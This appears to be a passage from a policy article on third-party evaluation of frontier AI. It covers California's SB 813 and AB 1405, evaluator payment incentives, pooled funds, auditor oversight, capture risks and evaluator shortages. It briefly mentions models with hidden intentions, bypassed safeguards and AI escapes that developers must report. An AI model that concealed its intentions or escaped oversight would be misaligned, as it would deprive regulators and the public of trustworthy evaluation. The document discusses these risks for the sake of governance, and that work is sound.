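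Licensing private firms is appealing because they can pay engineers more than a government can and can replace an outdated test within weeks. But the government must be able to observe the outcomes. It can count how often chatbots give dangerous medical advice, but not catastrophes that happen once in a thousand years, so a lenient firm might keep its licence and its customers for a long time.

Fathom, a policy non-profit, has turned a similar idea into draft laws. Its version, published in 2025, would have the government license independent verification organisations to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight these organisations could come to depend on developers' money and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Fathom also helped to draft the FRONTIER Act.

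California's SB 813 adopts the name but requires much less. By 2028 a state agency must publish criteria for recognising these organisations, covering their expertise, methods and independence. No developer has to hire one. An organisation may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, according to the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The state can suspend or end an organisation's recognition for reasons including conflicts of interest, poor records and weak cybersecurity.

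Under an early version of the bill, if a recognised body had certified a model, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim could show otherwise. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves this wording, which later versions dropped. The presumption would have created demand for certificates without requiring anyone to buy one. It would also have made lenient certifiers very valuable to careless developers, because a certificate would have helped them defend against lawsuits. Under the final law, a court may take an audit into account, but the audit doesn't settle the case.

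AB 1405, the companion law, covers auditors who check whether an AI system's controls comply with state law. The state must open a register by 2029, and from then on auditors must register before selling these audits. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). This should help customers who can't judge an auditor's quality, but only modestly, because an honest, registered auditor can still be bad at finding faults.

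### Paying evaluators to stay alert

A licence does not determine how much effort an evaluator will make. *Both Eyes Open* (2023), by Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han, studies this with a game-theoretic model. Private regulators choose between careful and superficial work, developers choose whether to cut corners, and both gradually copy the choices that earn others the most.

Bova and colleagues warn that paying evaluators a government bounty for every violation they catch can fail, because developers learn to adjust their behaviour to the evaluator they face. Suppose careful work costs an evaluator $300,000 more than superficial work, and the bounty is $1 million. A developer that knows it has a careful evaluator behaves well, so there is no violation to catch. A developer with a superficial evaluator cuts corners, but the evaluator misses it. Neither evaluator earns a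 bounty, and the careful one has spent $300,000 more, so over time careful evaluators leave the market or stop doing careful work.

Bova and colleagues recommend paying every evaluator unless the government finds that it missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught. With the same numbers, the careful evaluator receives $1 million and keeps $700,000 after the extra cost. If the government discovers half of missed violations, the superficial evaluator keeps $500,000 on average, so careful work pays better.

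The result depends on how often the government discovers a miss. If it discovers only one in ten, the superficial evaluator keeps $900,000 on average and does better than the careful one. For the careful evaluator to do better in this example, the government has to discover more than 30 per cent of misses. That is plausible for a safeguard that users bypass within days of release, but much less so for an AI model with hidden intentions. This analysis is also theoretical, and no government has tried such payments with AI evaluators.

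SB 813's ban on payments that depend on results rules out a bounty from the developer. The threat of losing recognition works a little like the payment that Bova and colleagues favour, since an evaluator whose failures come to light loses its future fees. But the threat depends on the state looking for those failures, and the law doesn't require it to repeat an evaluator's tests.

### What California's experts proposed in November

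Soon after signing both laws, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, decided they were too slow. His executive order in September brought forward the deadline for the SB 813 criteria to 1 May 2027 and for key work on the register to 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). In the order, he also asked experts to consider whether developers should have to host evaluators on site, as TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* reports.

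The experts' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November and comes from the state's Government Operations Agency, with advice from its emergency services office and four outsiders. Hadfield was one of the four, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), and the report clearly shows the influence of her earlier proposal. It proposes that the state set minimum standards for safety and security. Licensed private evaluators would turn the standards into tests and have enough access to assess each large developer continuously. They would give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

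This would fix the main weakness of the Illinois law, which is that developers write the standard themselves. METR's readers can't always see the evidence behind a disputed conclusion. Unredacted reports would let a regulator see it, even if the public couldn't.

The experts also want the state to consider assigning evaluators to developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing in October that evaluators were "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers. Assignment would relieve much of that pressure, because a developer couldn't drop an evaluator for being critical. Developers would apparently still pay the evaluators, since the proposals include a surcharge on auditors' fees. The surcharge would fund CalCompute, a public computing service, rather than the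 evaluators. The Gujarat experiment changed assignment and payment together, so it offers no direct evidence about assignment alone.

Officials could also act on evaluators' findings. With compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, they could order a developer to halt a model at once, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend the order. At present, an evaluator that finds such a danger can only tell the developer and, if its contract allows, the public.

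None of this is law. The legislature was due to return on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and supports the plan, explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* (Wiblin) that an ordinary law passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. An urgency measure would take effect as soon as the governor signed it, but it needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. A law passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends. Wiblin also expects developers to consider suing, for example over free speech or California's power to regulate beyond its borders.

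### A common fund for evaluators

Pooled funding separates the evaluator's income from the developer it evaluates. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) sets out one of the more detailed proposals. The proposal is modelled on Germany's TÜV, a group of inspection bodies that grew out of an association for inspecting and insuring steam boilers. More than 20 entrepreneurs founded the association after a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865.

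Developers would pay into an AI Assessment Fund, and charities could add to it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring the first members together, but an independent non-profit would run the fund. The fund would decide who qualifies as an assessor, choose one for each job and pay it. Assessors would have to stop working with a developer after a set period. They would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and developers that retaliated would face sanctions.

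Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company could contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For each of the largest companies, that would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million in 2025, an amount they compare with what large American companies pay for a financial audit. If five companies paid $30 million each, the fund would have $150 million a year. That would cover more than 140 evaluations at $1.05 million each, the earlier estimate for a team of eight working for 11 weeks. Contributions would rise automatically as companies built more data centres.

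If payments are based on capital spending, a developer that rents its computers from a cloud company could pay almost nothing while training a very dangerous model, because it spends little capital of its own. The formula would have to include rent or use total spending on computing instead.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a rate for the contributions but no rule for what the fund should pay for each assessment. Evaluators would have an incentive to work quickly if the fee were low and fixed, and slowly if they were paid by the day. The fund could set a budget based on the risk, ask qualified groups what they would do for that sum, and choose the best plan. Groups would then compete on the quality of their tests rather than on price.

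Contributions also need some legal force. If five developers each supplied a fifth of a voluntary fund, one that disliked a report could leave and cut the budget by 20 per cent. All five might also prefer mild reports, since any alarming finding could bring stricter laws for the whole industry. A compulsory levy with independent trustees would protect the fund from both kinds of pressure. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think-tank, suggested to Jefferson Public Radio that governments as well as companies should contribute.

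The TÜV bodies show why the payment rule matters, because their customers usually hire and pay them directly. In 2018 TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary, hired by the mining company Vale, certified that a mining dam at Brumadinho was stable. The dam collapsed in January 2019 and killed 270 people. The plan for AI would therefore have to improve on the present TÜV system.

### Who would check the evaluators?

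Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that would accredit evaluators of frontier AI and could withdraw accreditation. The government would approve its standards. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after Enron collapsed. PCAOB inspectors reopen a selection of completed audits and judge whether the auditor gathered enough evidence. The companies whose accounts need auditing pay for the PCAOB through a compulsory fee, set mostly in proportion to their market value, and the federal securities regulator approves the PCAOB's budget.

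Inspectors from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board found that auditors lacked sufficient evidence for their opinion in 46 per cent of the audits the board reviewed in 2023. The true rate across all audits is probably lower, because the board deliberately selects riskier ones. Still, the figure suggests that a profession with long-established standards can do poor work that clients and investors don't notice.

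There is some evidence that the inspections help. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) compared non-US auditors of US-listed companies, some in countries that let the board's inspectors in and others in countries that kept them out. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. The countries may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment would provide.

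An equivalent body for AI would supply the checks that Bova and colleagues' payment scheme needs. It could rerun a sample of an evaluator's tests, read the transcripts and compare the published summary with what the evaluator saw. But it would need staff at least as skilled as the evaluators and access to the same models. If it hired 20 people from METR and Apollo, it would improve the supervision of evaluators but leave fewer people to do the evaluations.

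Public institutes avoid the payment problem because taxpayers fund them, but Britain's AISI still depends on developers for access. The EU's AI Office has stronger powers. Under the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint experts to do so, demand access to the model, and fine a developer that refuses.

But governments have their own interests. In 2025 a new American administration dropped "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute and gave it more responsibility for the competitiveness of American AI. An institute may also hesitate to publish test results on a national champion's model if they would help foreign rivals. If both public institutes and licensed private firms tested models, it would be harder for either to withhold a finding.

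### Would developers do only the minimum?

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argues that organisations tend to do as little as possible when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law. He told Jefferson Public Radio that this can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes inside a company. New York City's audits and Illinois's reliance on each developer's own framework both fit his description.

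Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, replies that strong legal requirements can prevent testing done for show. Whether she is right depends on what the law requires. If it requires only a report, developers will produce a report. Even minimal compliance is useful, though, if developers must prove that nobody can steal a model or that a shutdown works while an evaluator tries to defeat the safeguards. Siegel-Singh adds that evaluators should share their results so that other evaluators can judge the work.

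### Capture

Rules written with an industry's help may end up serving the industry. SB 813 requires California's working groups on standards to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The engineers know things that officials don't, but their employers will be subject to the standards.

People also move between the two sides. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led California's 2025 expert report on frontier AI and is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. In that role, he welcomed the November proposals. He also contributed to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice. Another contributor has joined OpenAI, and a third now works at California's emergency services office. *Trust but Verify* discloses these moves, which show how small the pool of experts is but not that anyone's advice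 was biased.

Waiting periods between auditing a company and working for it would help. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law bars them only from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit. If METR's assessment of Anthropic had counted as an audit under that law, the team member who was discussing a job with Anthropic would have had to end those discussions or leave the assessment. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods in both directions, though in such a small field a long one would exclude many of the best candidates.

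### The burden on small firms

A yearly audit could hurt a start-up far more than Google. Illinois avoids most of this problem with its revenue threshold. For a company with $500 million in revenue, an evaluation costing $1.05 million would take about 0.2 per cent of that, though staff time answering the auditor's questions would add to the cost. But a developer with billions from investors and few sales could fall below the threshold and train a frontier model without having to commission an audit.

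Registration fees could be a heavy burden on small evaluators. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) analysis estimated that an earlier version of the auditor scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. If 50 auditors had to cover all of that equally through registration fees, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large consulting firm could easily afford this, but a non-profit with ten employees might have to cut a researcher's post. The state could instead base fees on auditors' income or charge developers.

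### Standards before the science is ready

Singer and colleagues describe a dilemma for legislators. AI changes so quickly that an early rule may entrench a method that doesn't work, but waiting leaves people exposed to danger. For example, a law that prescribed METR's 228 time-horizon tasks of January 2026 would have been out of date by May.

Legislators can avoid this by writing duties into the law and leaving methods to a body that can change them. SB 813 does this by requiring the agency to review its criteria regularly and revise them as technology changes. Some duties also need very little new science. A developer can report an escape within 48 hours, keep its test environments secure and let an evaluator talk to staff, whatever researchers conclude about measuring deception. The objection is much stronger against a pass mark for release, because nobody yet knows how to set one.

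Singer and colleagues see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, because it makes developers disclose their practices and report incidents. That is a good reason to begin with modest rules, but delay is also risky, because evidence about rare catastrophes may arrive too late to be useful.

### Are there enough evaluators?

Wiblin wants the rules quickly but concedes that there aren't yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every developer in depth. The severity of the shortage depends on what the law requires. If eight companies each needed one audit a year by eight people working for 11 weeks, the audits would take 704 person-weeks, which is a year's work for about 15 full-time people. Existing firms could probably supply them by 2028. If each company instead had two six-person teams working inside it all year, as California's plan for continuous assessment might require, the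 total would be 96 people, roughly twice METR's staff.

Skills are scarcer than these totals suggest. Guidelines that O'Shaughnessy co-wrote say that a proper evaluation may need experts in cybersecurity, privacy, mental health, bias and physical safety, and should also examine incentives inside the company. Few organisations employ all these experts. Brundage and colleagues suggest accrediting evaluators for particular specialities and letting them form consortia, so that a biosecurity group could handle one part of an audit and a security firm another.

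Legal protection for outside researchers would increase the supply of evaluations at little public cost. Brundage and colleagues want "safe harbours" that shield people who test models in good faith and follow accepted practices. A university group could then test a released model without an invitation and without fearing a lawsuit or a closed account. It still couldn't examine unreleased models or a developer's internal agents.

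A deadline could also draw people into the field, because a firm that knows eight companies must hire auditors in 2028 has a reason to start training staff in 2027. But if a legislature sets the date before there are enough qualified auditors, regulators may approve whoever applies. The EU's code avoids this by letting a developer go without an outside evaluator when it can't find a qualified one, but that exception will excuse developers from many evaluations for as long as the shortage lasts.
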